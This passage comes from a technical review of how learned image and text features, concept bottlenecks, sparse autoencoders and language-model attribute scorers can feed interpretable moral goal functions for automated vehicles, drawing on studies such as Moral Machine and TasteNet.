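In the cycling models, an extra minute of travel time has a weight of −0.11 if the model leaves out the street, −0.23 with named street attributes and −0.10 with the learned term. The survey's design probably tended to pair faster routes with less pleasant streets, so if the model leaves out the street, people who chose a slow, pleasant route would seem not to mind the extra time. The learned term predicted choices at least as well as the named attributes, so it should have corrected this, but it barely changed the weight on time. As a result, avoiding one traffic light is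 worth 2.4 minutes of cycling in one of the two street models and 1.4 in the other. A model with a learned term can therefore predict choices well and still have misleading weights.

The learned term can also be unreliable when samples are small. Kastelein also trained a separate model for each purpose of walking. The one for walks to public transport predicted 91.2% of its training choices but only 74.6% of new ones, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training data. For walks to work or school, the learned term did worse than travel time alone (64.0% against 68.2%), although tuning the settings for that purpose reversed the result.

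Image embeddings are hard to interpret, as Garrido-Valenzuela acknowledges in *Pixels · People · Places* (2026), so Kastelein tested the learned term by using generative AI to add greenery, traffic, rubbish or benches to eight photographs. Greenery generally raised the score and traffic generally lowered it, while rubbish and benches had no consistent effect. In one photograph, extra greenery lowered the score for walking home by 0.229, perhaps because the edit also covered much of the pavement.

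### Moral dilemmas redrawn as pictures

Sifringer and Alahi (2023), in *Images in Discrete Choice Modeling*, tested the method on the Moral Machine, the online game about whom a driverless car should spare. They took 40,000 dilemmas in which either outcome would kill pedestrians, and held back a quarter of the data for testing. No player's answers appeared in both the training and test sets.

The game stored its dilemmas as tables, so the researchers redrew each scene by placing pictures of the characters on a street background. The images added no information about who was at risk. The researchers then trained a plain logit on the tables alone and a logit with a learned term on both the tables and the images.

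Adding the images raised accuracy from 78.1% to 79.4%, but it also changed the weights, even though both models were fitted to the same answers. To make the models comparable, Sifringer and Alahi divided every weight by the weight for a girl. In the plain logit, a criminal counted 0.15 times as much as a girl, and a dog counted 0.23 times as much. With the images, the criminal rose to 0.46 and the dog to 0.37. Someone who read only the weights would conclude from the plain logit that people would rather save a dog than a criminal, and would conclude the opposite from the model with images.

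In practice an image usually shows something that the table omits. To imitate this, they deleted the attribute "man" from the table but left the men in the images. The old man's weight in the plain logit then fell from 0.31 to −0.05, probably because the game often set an old man against a younger one. With the younger man missing from the table, people who saved him seemed to be letting the old man die to save nobody.

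Ideally, the network would learn only about the missing men, and the other weights would return to their earlier values. The table shows how the actual results differed, along with the results after the researchers painted over every character except the men.

| Weight relative to a girl | Full table | Full table and images | "Man" deleted | "Man" deleted, images added | "Man" deleted, images painted over |
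|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.28 | −0.21 | 0.14 |
| Old man | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Female athlete | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Dog | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Total error, all weights | 0 | 2.62 | 4.25 | 2.87 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy | 78.1% | 79.4% | 77.0% | 79.4% | 78.3% |

The total error is the sum of how far each weight is from its value in the plain logit with the full table. When attributes were missing from the table, adding the learned term for images reduced this error from 4.25 to 2.87. This is still about as large as the error of 2.62 that adding the images caused when the table was full.

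This measure treats the plain logit's weights as correct, which is debatable if people don't simply add characters up. Sifringer and Alahi defend it by showing that a more flexible model did little better. Using a broader set of dilemmas, a small neural network trained on the table alone reached 75% accuracy, compared with the logit's 74%.

### Why the network relearns what the table already says

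Suppose that a named attribute x is visible in the image, so that a network can compute it as h(image) = x. Then for any number c,

weight × x + learned term = (weight − c) × x + (learned term + c × h(image))

In the solid-line example, an injury had a weight of −1.2. If the image shows the person who would be hurt, the network can return −0.5 for that person while the weight shrinks to −0.7. The total is still −1.2 and every prediction stays the same, so the choices can't determine the split between the weight and the network, which then depends on details of the training. Sifringer and Alahi started the named weights at the plain logit's estimates and gave them a learning rate 20 times the network's, but the weights still drifted.

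Unlike the weighted sum, the network can also give a third victim less weight than the first, or treat a child differently when the child is crossing on red. Such patterns improve predictions, but to use them the network has to recognise children and count victims, which the table already records. Images could therefore raise accuracy without adding any new information.

Even if the injury weight were frozen at −1.2, the network could still change an injury's total effect on utility. If the network adds −0.5 for the same injury, the injury lowers utility by 1.7. A network can also learn to use an attribute that a regulator has removed from the table.

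Sifringer and Alahi tried to separate the two kinds of information inside the network. In one version, the network had to reconstruct the table from the image and also produce one leftover number. Only the leftover number went into the utility. A penalty kept the weights on the reconstructed attributes close to those in the logit, to prevent the leftover number from determining the whole prediction. The total error was 3.40, worse than the 2.87 without any fix.

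In the other version, the network compressed the image into a list of numbers that it was trained to keep independent of each other. It was also trained to reconstruct the table from some of these numbers, and only the rest could affect the utility. The error was 2.58, a small improvement.

Neither design removed the cause, because the network still computed the leftover numbers from the whole image and training still adjusted them to predict choices. Information about children and victims helps predict choices, so it ended up in the leftover numbers too.

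### Painting over the redundant parts

Sifringer and Alahi succeeded by removing the information from the images before the network received them. They put black boxes over every character except the men, which reduced the error to 0.41. They also varied the size of the boxes and added extra ones at random so that the network couldn't count the hidden characters. When they replaced the boxes with street background, the error fell to 0.18.

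The model with painted-over images was 78.3% accurate, about one percentage point below the model with complete images. Keeping the weights readable caused this drop because the network could no longer combine named attributes in ways that a weighted sum can't.

The boxes have to cover each character thoroughly, because the error grew when they hid less. The error shrank when the table and the images overlapped in only some of the scenes, so a small amount of redundancy does little harm.

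The researchers could cover the characters because they had placed them there. For real photographs, they propose training a second network to predict the table from the image, finding the regions it relies on, and erasing those. They did not test this on photographs, and it would be difficult on a street. A child's age shows in height and gait, but also in a school bag, an accompanying adult or a school sign across the road. The network can still use the sign if it isn't erased. Erasing the whole child, however, also removes all the information about the child that isn't in the table, such as whether the child has noticed the car, which the learned term was supposed to capture.

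Physical harm is harder still, because no separate region of the image corresponds to it. How badly someone would be hurt depends on distances, angles and speeds, and the cues to these are spread across much of the scene.

The housing survey avoided the problem by pairing photographs with costs at random. A survey about driving can't pair photographs with harms at random, because people will accept that any street might have any rent, but not that a car will severely injure someone on an empty road.

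### Letting a network set the weights

Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, instead use a network to set the weights on the named attributes. Their model, TasteNet, produces these weights from a person's characteristics, such as income, and then multiplies them by the attributes as usual. It can therefore change how much travel time matters, which they argue the learned term in a Learning Multinomial Logit can't do because it only raises or lowers an option's score. TasteNet can also restrict a weight's sign, so that a longer journey never counts as an advantage.

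In a test with 14,000 simulated choices, the value of time depended on combinations of income, full-time work and flexible hours. TasteNet correctly predicted 78.6% of new choices. Logit models that left out some of those combinations predicted about 72%, and one with the correct formula predicted 78.5%.

A vehicle's designers could use the scene instead of the person as the input to such a network, so that crossing a solid line would count for more when traffic is approaching. Every contribution to utility would then come through a named attribute, and a sign restriction could ensure that an injury never counts in an action's favour. But the network could only adjust the importance of harms already in the table, so an action with none of those harms would score zero whatever the image showed.

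## Learned attributes that people can name

A network that only adjusts the weights on named harms still needs someone to name them. Some researchers therefore let a network find the attributes in images or texts and then check whether people can name them. If people can, each attribute gets an ordinary weight that a regulator can read and dispute.

*Combining Discrete Choice Models and Neural Networks through Embeddings* (Arkoudi, Azevedo and Pereira, 2021) was an early attempt to fix the meaning of the learned numbers in advance, by tying each dimension of an embedding to one of the options travellers could choose. A category such as "student" gets a high number on an option's dimension if students tend to choose that option. In a vehicle, a dimension for braking would show that something about the scene favours braking, but not what it is.

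### Watches that differ in one part

In *Generative Interpretable Visual Design*, Sisodia, Burnap and Kumar (2024) wanted to run a choice experiment on the look of watches without deciding beforehand which parts of the design to vary. They started from photographs of 6,187 watches that Christie's auctioned between 2010 and 2020.

The attributes came from a variational autoencoder, which contains two networks. An encoder compresses a photograph into 20 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the photograph from them. Training penalises poor reconstructions and statistical dependence between the numbers. The aim is disentanglement, where each number controls one thing a person would recognise. For example, raising one number might darken a watch's strap without changing the rest of the watch.

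Statistical independence isn't enough to achieve this. Suppose z1 is dial colour and z2 is strap colour, and the two are independent and follow the same standard bell curve. Now mix them with the rotation from the solid-line example:

a = 0.6 × z1 + 0.8 × z2

b = −0.8 × z1 + 0.6 × z2

The variance of each new number is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. So a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation will redraw every watch equally well. But raising a darkens both the dial and the strap. Sisodia and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, which shows that every disentangled list has infinitely many entangled equivalents, so no one can tell from images alone which list is right.

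The usual remedy is to label images with the true attributes, but that requires knowing the attributes in advance. Sisodia and colleagues instead used facts already in the auction records. They added a third network to predict a watch's brand, period and type of movement from the same 20 numbers. Brands tend to have a recognisable look, so this should favour numbers that correspond to visible parts. It is not guaranteed to, because the third network could undo a rotation just as the decoder can.

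Adding the extra facts helped in practice. The researchers trained the model from ten random starting points and measured how well its numbers matched between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.131 without the extra facts to 0.398 with them, which is still far from 1, so another run could produce somewhat different attributes. The best facts to use also depend on the product. Price worked less well than brand for watches but was a relatively good choice for sneakers.

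Only six of the 20 numbers visibly changed the picture, and the researchers named them by looking at the pictures. They then showed 99 people a diagram of the parts of a watch and then rows of generated watches in which only one number changed, and asked which part was changing. To test the model's scale, they asked another 300 people which pairs of watches looked more alike.

| Attribute | Agreed on the changing part | Agreed with the model's scale | Average weight in the choice experiment |
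|---|---|---|---|
| Strap colour | 88% | 92% | −1.7 |
| Dial shape | 87% | 68% | 0.02 |
| Dial colour | 80% | 92% | 0.41 |
| Rim colour | 79% | 88% | −0.60 |
| Dial size | 76% | 83% | 0.36 |
| Knob size | 70% | 85% | −0.26 |

Agreement on the changing part averages 80% in these figures, although the paper's text gives 86%. The sign of each weight depends on which end of its scale the model happened to make positive, so it has no meaning on its own.

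The weights come from a choice experiment with generated images. Sisodia and colleagues used low, medium and high levels of each of the six attributes, and the decoder generated a watch image for each of the 3⁶ = 729 combinations. After exclusions, the sample was 253 people, who each chose one watch from each of 15 pairs. Generating the images this way restores the control that a designer loses with ordinary embeddings, without requiring an illustrator.

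A model with separate weights for each person predicted 71.6% of held-out choices, compared with 68.3% for a pretrained image network. The comparison is uneven because the image network used people's demographics instead of personal weights. A small neural network given the six attributes and the same demographics reached 67.5%, and two other machine-learning methods reached about 69%. Six attributes that people can name therefore predicted choices about as well as the image network did. But the decoder had generated every image from those attributes, so the images contained no other information, whereas a photograph of a street would contain much more.

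Streets are harder to model than watches in other ways too. Two of the researchers told Feng and Meng (*This Deep-Learning Method Unlocks New Possibilities for Segment-Specific Product Design*) that the method suits products made of separate parts, such as eyeglasses, and would struggle with paintings. Every watch photograph was centred, with a similar size and background, whereas a pedestrian can be anywhere in a scene or absent from it. Sisodia and colleagues also list small or detailed objects as a weakness of variational autoencoders. A cyclist half hidden behind a van covers few pixels, so a decoder can copy the street almost perfectly and leave the cyclist out. Training favours numbers that explain how pictures differ, whether or not the differences matter morally.

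### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by starting with attributes that people have already named. One part of the network scores an image on concepts that people have labelled in the training data, such as "severe injury" or "solid line". Another part predicts the decision from those scores alone. If that second part is a weighted sum, the result is a logit model whose attribute values come from a network. An auditor can overwrite a wrong score and see whether the decision changes.

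A learned score can reflect attributes other than the one it is named after. Suppose a regulator has banned age as an attribute, and a vehicle must choose between severely injuring an adult and severely injuring a child. The correct score for "severe injury" is 1 in both cases. If people's choices in the training data favoured the child, the network can lower its prediction error by scoring the adult's injury 0.9 and the child's 1.0. With a weight of −6 on severe injury, the utilities are −5.4 and −6.0, and the model predicts that 65% of people will spare the child, so age affects the result despite the ban.

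Researchers call this leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it by comparing each predicted concept with its true value:

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept, decision) − I(true concept, decision)] / H(decision))

H is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone looks at the concepts, and I is how much of that uncertainty a concept removes. *CBM-Bench* then averages the result over all concepts.

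*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this leakage measure for four designs, each trained once. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, meaning that the average predicted concept removed about five percentage points more of the uncertainty than its true value did. Two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. An energy-based design scored 0.002, but it did so by bypassing its concepts and predicting the answer from the image. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the decision depends on the concepts.

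*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly, by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that still predicts well must be passing other information through its concept scores. The paper's own model, which allows for dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage. An earlier "label-free" design leaked strongly because its last layer predicted the answer from the exact values of the scores.

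Correcting a leaky model's scores can also make it less accurate, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out. In the injury example, an auditor who corrects 0.9 to 1 removes the hidden age effect, and the prediction falls from 65% to 50%. The paper reduced leakage in its experiments by restricting the model to intended relationships among the concepts and between the concepts and the decision.

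*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, which is to round every score to yes or no before the decision. Both injuries then score 1 and the age effect disappears. The model becomes worse at predicting people who do care about age, but that is what the regulator asked for. Rounding doesn't help if the network gives a false "yes" on some other concept whenever it detects a child.

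Some researchers blame leakage on concept lists that are too short. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes one proposal that adds unnamed concepts to capture whatever the named ones miss. These unnamed concepts amount to a learned term, and the Moral Machine experiment with images showed that such a term easily absorbs part of the weight of the named attributes.

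### Features inside language models

For text, researchers look for nameable attributes in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a passage. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by turning the activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimises:

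‖x − decode(encode(x))‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in encode(x))

Here x is the original list of activations, and λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. The entries of the longer list are called features. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what those texts have in common, usually with a language model's help. For example, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports a feature that GPT-4o labelled as ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

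In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder as attributes in a logit model. They studied seven datasets of choices between two answers, most of them written by chatbots. They trained the autoencoder, which had 32 features, on the difference between the two answers' embeddings, and only about four features were active for a typical pair. The weights were easy to interpret. For example, in one dataset, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points. On average, predictions from the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as those of a fine-tuned reward model.

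To test the labels, Movva and colleagues had another language model judge, from the label alone, which answer in a pair showed the feature more. They kept a label if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature across 300 pairs. With 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so a label could account for as little as 3% of the variation in its feature. People's written reasons for their choices provide better evidence, because the method never used those reasons. About 60% of them matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

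A label can also be wrong even when it fits every example. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched 14 sparse autoencoders, trained on seven language models, for features that separate moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", so that the language model would continue with a word like "wrong". A feature that responds to these prompts could therefore be responding to moral content or just to the word "morally". The researchers swapped the endings and measured the average activation of the 91 features they had found in one autoencoder.

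| Subject of the prompt | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

A neutral phrase ending in "morally" activated the "moral" features nearly 14 times as strongly as a moral phrase without that word. Liga and colleagues then wrote new phrases, and five people checked which were about morality. In all 14 autoencoders, neutral phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, activated these features at least 70% as strongly as moral phrases did when both ended in "morally".

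The language models themselves could recognise moral matters. When Liga and colleagues had 14 models categorise phrases by subject, the models matched the human annotators 81% to 92% of the time. The first search went wrong because its moral and neutral prompts differed in wording as well as subject. A second search compared moral phrases with phrases about manners, prudence, taste and evidence that had the same ending, and found features in 11 autoencoders that responded more to moral content. However, the autoencoders captured little of the difference between, say, comforting and mocking a crying child, so some moral distinctions may not show up in any feature.

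Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found clearer moral structure. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They computed a direction for each concern by taking the average activations for scenarios about it and subtracting the average for other scenarios. In all seven base models they tested, the five directions helped distinguish Reddit posts that people had labelled with the matching concern. These posts don't all end in the same cue word, so the result can't have the same explanation as the "morally" features. But the separation was sometimes weak, and posts about authority may also share a topic, such as the police.

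### Checking that a label fits

Before a learned attribute gets a weight in a goal function, people who haven't seen its proposed name should be able to name it from examples. Approval of a ready-made label is weaker evidence. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model named directions in an embedding, and people approved or removed what the system inferred from their choices. When the choices were between films, people preferred the profiles that used their corrections, although the corrections didn't improve predictions. The examples should also include texts that barely activate the attribute, so that people can notice if an "injury" attribute responds just as strongly to "nobody was injured".

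Changing the attribute should also change what its name implies and leave everything else unchanged. In a language model, researchers can test this by adding a feature or direction to the activations and observing the answers. Yu and colleagues did this with their moral directions, and scores on a moral questionnaire moved as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. But when Liga and colleagues added a direction built from non-moral judgments, all 14 of their models gave more favourable answers about moral conduct, manners and harvests. If the test had included only moral questions, this direction would have looked specifically moral. For a goal function, strengthening "severe injury" should lower an action's utility without changing its score for legality.

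The attribute should keep its value when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and counted how many also activated it. Of 1,347 features that had scored well on interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor quality in the new texts doesn't explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The true failure rate may well be higher, because the researchers had already excluded about four-fifths of the features for being rare or for not responding to shortened versions of their own examples.

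One known cause is that a general feature can stay inactive when a more specific one is active. A "math" feature, for instance, may not respond to a text about algebra, because training favours using as few features as possible. If an "injury" feature stayed inactive when a "fracture" feature was active, and the goal function had a weight only for injury, the function would assign no penalty to breaking a cyclist's leg.

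## Language models that read scenarios and score attributes

With an extractor, someone first names an attribute, such as how badly a cyclist would be hurt, and a language model then reads a description of the scene and gives the attribute a value. A simple formula, such as a weighted sum, turns the attribute values into a judgment. A sparse autoencoder instead produces features first, and researchers then have to work out what they mean. They can misinterpret them, as with the "moral" features in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that mostly responded to the word "morally".

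A language model can both propose the attributes and score them. It proposes the list once, and people can review it before anyone uses it. But the model has to score the attributes again in every scene, and nobody has time to check those scores on the road.

### Predicting when people accept a broken rule

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, using 148 scenarios about breaking a rule from three groups of earlier experiments. In one group, people cut in line, for instance because they are about to throw up. In another, a stranger offers a man money to damage his neighbour's property. The third has an invented rule against cannonballing into a summer camp's pool, because the splashes would ruin the art in a nearby tent. Many people had judged each scenario, so the researchers could try to predict what share of them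 found the act acceptable.

GPT-4 scored the attributes in all three variants of the pipeline:

1. GPT-4 also chose the attributes. The researchers showed it all the scenarios in a group and asked which information mattered most for deciding whether each act was acceptable. It then picked an answer format for each attribute: yes or no, a scale from −50 to 50, or any number. In a separate chat for each scenario, it gave the values, or "n/a" if they were unknown or didn't apply. A linear regression fitted the weights to people's judgments.
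2. The attributes and answer scales came from the earlier experiments. For example, GPT-4 had to say whether the children in the art tent would be distracted, from "definitely no" (1) to "definitely yes" (4). The weights again came from a regression.
3. The attributes were the same as in the second variant, but the values went into formulas that psychologists had already developed. The pool rule had no such formula, so the researchers used a regression there.

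The formula for Hank is a logit with two attributes:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp[−γ × (offer − β × repair cost)])

Here γ sets how strongly judgments respond to money, and β sets how much a dollar of damage counts against a dollar of payment.

The table compares the variants to GPT-4's direct judgments of the scenarios and to formulas that used people's own scores for the attributes. F1 combines the share of acts labeled acceptable that really are acceptable with the share of all acceptable acts that the method finds. A perfect score is 100.

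| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges directly | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 chooses and scores attributes, regression | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Attributes from theory, GPT-4 scores, regression | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Attributes from theory, GPT-4 scores, formulas | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Attributes from theory, people score, formulas | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

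The differences in F1 between GPT-4's direct judgments and the three variants mean little, because the direct score varied by about four points across four paraphrases of the question. The pipeline's accuracies are consistent with a test set of 126 scenarios. If the test set was that size, choosing attributes from theory added one correct answer and using people's scores added five more.

The pipeline predicted how many people would accept an act with an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.29 when GPT-4 judged directly. Part of this advantage comes from fitting the regressions to people's judgments, which GPT-4 didn't have. The pipeline's verdicts were about as good as GPT-4's own, and it also produced a list of values that a critic can check.

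A second experiment showed a larger benefit. The task was to judge whether someone may use a powerful new fishing hook, which does little harm if few people use it but wipes out the fish if too many do. GPT-4's direct verdicts were right only half the time. When GPT-4 instead estimated the consequences and a formula made the judgment, every verdict was right.

This version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and is far behind current models. Newer studies have used other scenarios, so they don't show whether better models' scores would be closer to people's on these ones. Greater accuracy might not bring them closer, because some of GPT-4's scores were already more accurate than people's.

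### Actual and perceived values

GPT-4's estimates of the cost of repairing Hank's damage were close to the correct figure, while people often overestimated it. Kwon and colleagues conclude that this accuracy made GPT-4's scores worse at predicting moral judgments, because people base those judgments on the damage they imagine.

Suppose the stranger offers $1,000, the repair costs $500, β is 1 and γ is 0.002 (all invented numbers). With the true cost, the formula predicts that 73% of people will find the act acceptable. If people believe the repair costs $1,200, the formula predicts 40%.

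A forecast of public opinion should therefore use the perceived value, but a vehicle deciding what to do should generally use the actual value, because people who want it to avoid injuries presumably mean real injuries. If onlookers wrongly believe that a slow bump will break someone's leg, a vehicle that relies on their belief could take a serious risk to prevent an injury that wouldn't have happened.

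Researchers should estimate the weights from the attribute values that people had in mind when they answered, since pairing their judgments with other values distorts the weights. The vehicle can then apply those weights to actual values. A designed choice experiment makes it fairly easy to know what people had in mind because the table states how bad the injury is, although respondents may still picture it differently.

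But people aren't always mistaken when their estimates differ from the official figures. In the fishing experiment, people expected worse outcomes as the number of users approached the harmful threshold, while GPT-4 matched the experimenters' figures exactly. People may have doubted that anyone knows precisely where such a threshold lies. If so, replacing their estimates with the experimenters' figures would remove a legitimate concern about uncertainty.

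Researchers could test this by telling people the correct figure and asking them again. If people change their judgments, the original estimate was probably a mistake. If they don't, the goal function may need another attribute.

A responsibility score can't be checked against a record the way a damage estimate can be checked against a repair bill. The best available standard for whether someone is "partly responsible" is the judgment of well-informed people, so the main test of an extractor for such attributes is how well it agrees with them.

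### Naming what separates people's judgments

People's judgments can also help identify the attributes. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, wrote 50 scenarios for each of six actions, such as stealing or lying for self-interest. Each of 101 people, mostly Spanish or French, answered "blame", "neutral" or "support" for 50 of the 300 scenarios, so each scenario received about 17 answers.

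For each action, a program grouped scenarios that had drawn similar answers. It measured how far a scenario was from a group with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over the three answers of p × ln(p / q)

where p is an answer's share in the scenario and q is its share in the group. A scenario joined the nearest group if the divergence was below 0.12, and started a new group otherwise. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn at night. The answers were 18% blame, 24% neutral and 59% support. They are about 0.06 away from a group with 8%, 33% and 59%, so the scenario belongs there.

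A language model then read the groups of scenarios and, for each group, named five features that its scenarios shared and other groups lacked. The instructions ruled out evaluative words such as "justified". The model marked each feature as present or absent in every scenario, and the researchers fitted a weight to each feature. The method predicted the judgment of a scenario by finding the group that best matched the scenario's features and taking that group's most common answer.

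Morlat and colleagues report that this roughly doubled agreement with the majority of people, from about 30% to 60%. The 30% is an average over three language models and appears to count answers in the wrong format as misses. One of the smaller models, Llama 8B, gave many such answers. The largest, Qwen 80B, gave none and matched the majority 45% of the time, so it is a fairer comparison. The table gives its results, averaged over prompts, and the results with features the researchers assigned by hand.

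| Action | Qwen judges directly | Features named by Qwen | Features assigned by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% | 90% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% | 44% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% | 74% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% | 94% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% | 32% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% | 20% |
| Average | 45% | 59% | 59% |

Qwen's features improved on its direct judgments for three actions and did worse for the other three. Hand-made features had the same average but did well on very different actions. For illegal protests, they reached 94%, compared with 54% for Qwen's features, which probably left out something that mattered to people.

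The pipeline's results may also be too favourable. The researchers held out two scenarios at a time when fitting the weights, but the language model seems to have read the complete groups, including the held-out scenarios, when it named the features. Some features, such as "toys from peers" and "fruit from stall", are so specific that they may describe only one or two scenarios.

The language model also scored details that the scenarios didn't state. One scenario says only that a father steals food to feed his starving children. In the published example, the model marked it as theft from neighbours, from warehouses and from a fruit stall, and also as theft of cafeteria snacks, during a disaster. Morlat and colleagues consider these scores consistent with what a person would give, but the scenario doesn't support any of them. A yes-or-no format has no option for "not stated", whereas Kwon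 and colleagues allowed "n/a". An extractor for a vehicle would need such an option, because without one it might report a right of way that doesn't exist.

### Finding the relevant attributes in a messy story

Most test scenarios leave out everything irrelevant, which makes the attributes easy to find. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They asked ordinary people and six language models to list the morally relevant features of 12 published scenarios. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers without being told to look for any particular feature.

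Four of the six models did better than people. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons. The test was fairly demanding because the researchers had picked the best of four to six human answers for each scenario.

They then repeated the experiment with 12 new stories that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. Three of the models now did worse than people, and none did significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won only about 41% of comparisons. Professional philosophers did no better than other people.

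The irrelevant details may not explain the whole change, because the models' training data could have included the published scenarios but not the new ones. The models are also from early 2025 or before.

A follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), added irrelevant information to scenarios and checked whether eight newer models still listed the same features. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar. This consistency is encouraging, although a model that omits the same feature every time would also pass. A goal function needs the same attributes in every scene, so it is safer to fix the list once, as Kwon and colleagues did for each group of scenarios.

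*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) extracts attributes from the reasons a judge gives for its verdicts. When a language model grades research papers, for instance, the method might find "rigour" and "novelty", score each paper on both and add up the scores to explain the grade. Applied to ethics, the method would explain a language model's verdicts, which may differ from the public's.

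After listing the attributes, a researcher has to decide how they enter the utility, including which ones interact. Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, asked twelve versions of seven language models to propose formulas for a logit model. Proprietary models often gave sensible ones, especially with structured instructions, while open models such as Llama and Gemma did poorly. Some models did better with only a description of the variables than with the full dataset. A researcher could therefore ask a model for suggestions before running a survey and design the choice tasks to test the proposed interactions.

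### How closely the scores match people's

Language models can score short, clear descriptions very well. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate 229 acts on a five-level scale from extreme wrong to extreme virtue. Its rating matched the median rating from three people for 90.4% of the acts and was within one level of it for all but one act. But each description was a single sentence about one act, and the researchers had added 80 extreme acts, which are presumably the easiest to rate.

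In the same study, asking the models for a verdict would have hidden disagreement among the human participants, which is a reason to combine the scores with a formula instead. Ten models compared people who had each done two things. The sum of the models' ratings of the separate acts explained 73% of the variation in their ratings of the people. However, all ten rated someone with one extreme virtue and a minor wrong above someone with two minor virtues, even when the totals were almost equal. On five such comparisons, the models all gave the higher rating to the same person, while the 25 human participants were divided.

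Scores for responsibility are much less reliable. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame, with four possible answers from "no" to "high". In one scenario, a general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose which one. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of the buildings. The platoon leader knows and chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the strike.

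The best model overall, Grok-4.3, matched the human answer 58% of the time. The researchers had kept only the 87% of original questions on which two psychologists, answering independently, agreed. On responsibility alone, the best model scored 57%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 41%.

The errors also depended on the kind of case. GPT-5-mini matched people's answers about responsibility 63% of the time when the person in the scenario had acted deliberately, but only 42% when they hadn't. This gap could matter on the road, where people often put themselves at risk by accident. The pattern varied by model, so each extractor would need its own test.

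The study also shows that good attribute values aren't enough to predict people's answers. The researchers recorded five attributes for each person, including intention, foreknowledge and whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm. They then applied a fixed rule based on psychological theory to these trusted values to predict the answers. The rule was right 47% of the time for blame and 34% for responsibility, much less often than the best language models. Kwon and colleagues had more success with a simple formula partly because they fitted its weights to people's judgments.

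Asking the language models to consider the five attributes before answering raised average accuracy only slightly, from 40.5% to 41.9%. The models averaged 43.1% when simply told to reason step by step.

In healthcare scenarios, models' ratings came closer to people's. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared how models and people rated patients' responsibility for a harmful behaviour, for the disease that followed and for being deprived of treatment. Their ratings were similar for the behaviour. For the disease and the deprivation of treatment, models that reason before answering still matched people closely, but other models assigned less responsibility. However, the models did not act on these ratings when they made decisions. A pipeline can use the models' ratings and make the decision with weights that come from the public.

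*StereoTales* (2026) compared ratings of how harmful stereotypes are and found that Gemini and Gemma models rated harm too low, by up to about one point. Most of the difference between model families was a constant shift, which is easy to correct. If an extractor rates the harm of every action one point too low, both utilities in a weighted sum change by the same amount and the decision stays the same. But the six-attribute goal function for vehicles also has a fixed boundary between minor and severe injuries, and a constant shift could put a severe injury on the wrong side of it.

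### Rewording, translation and images

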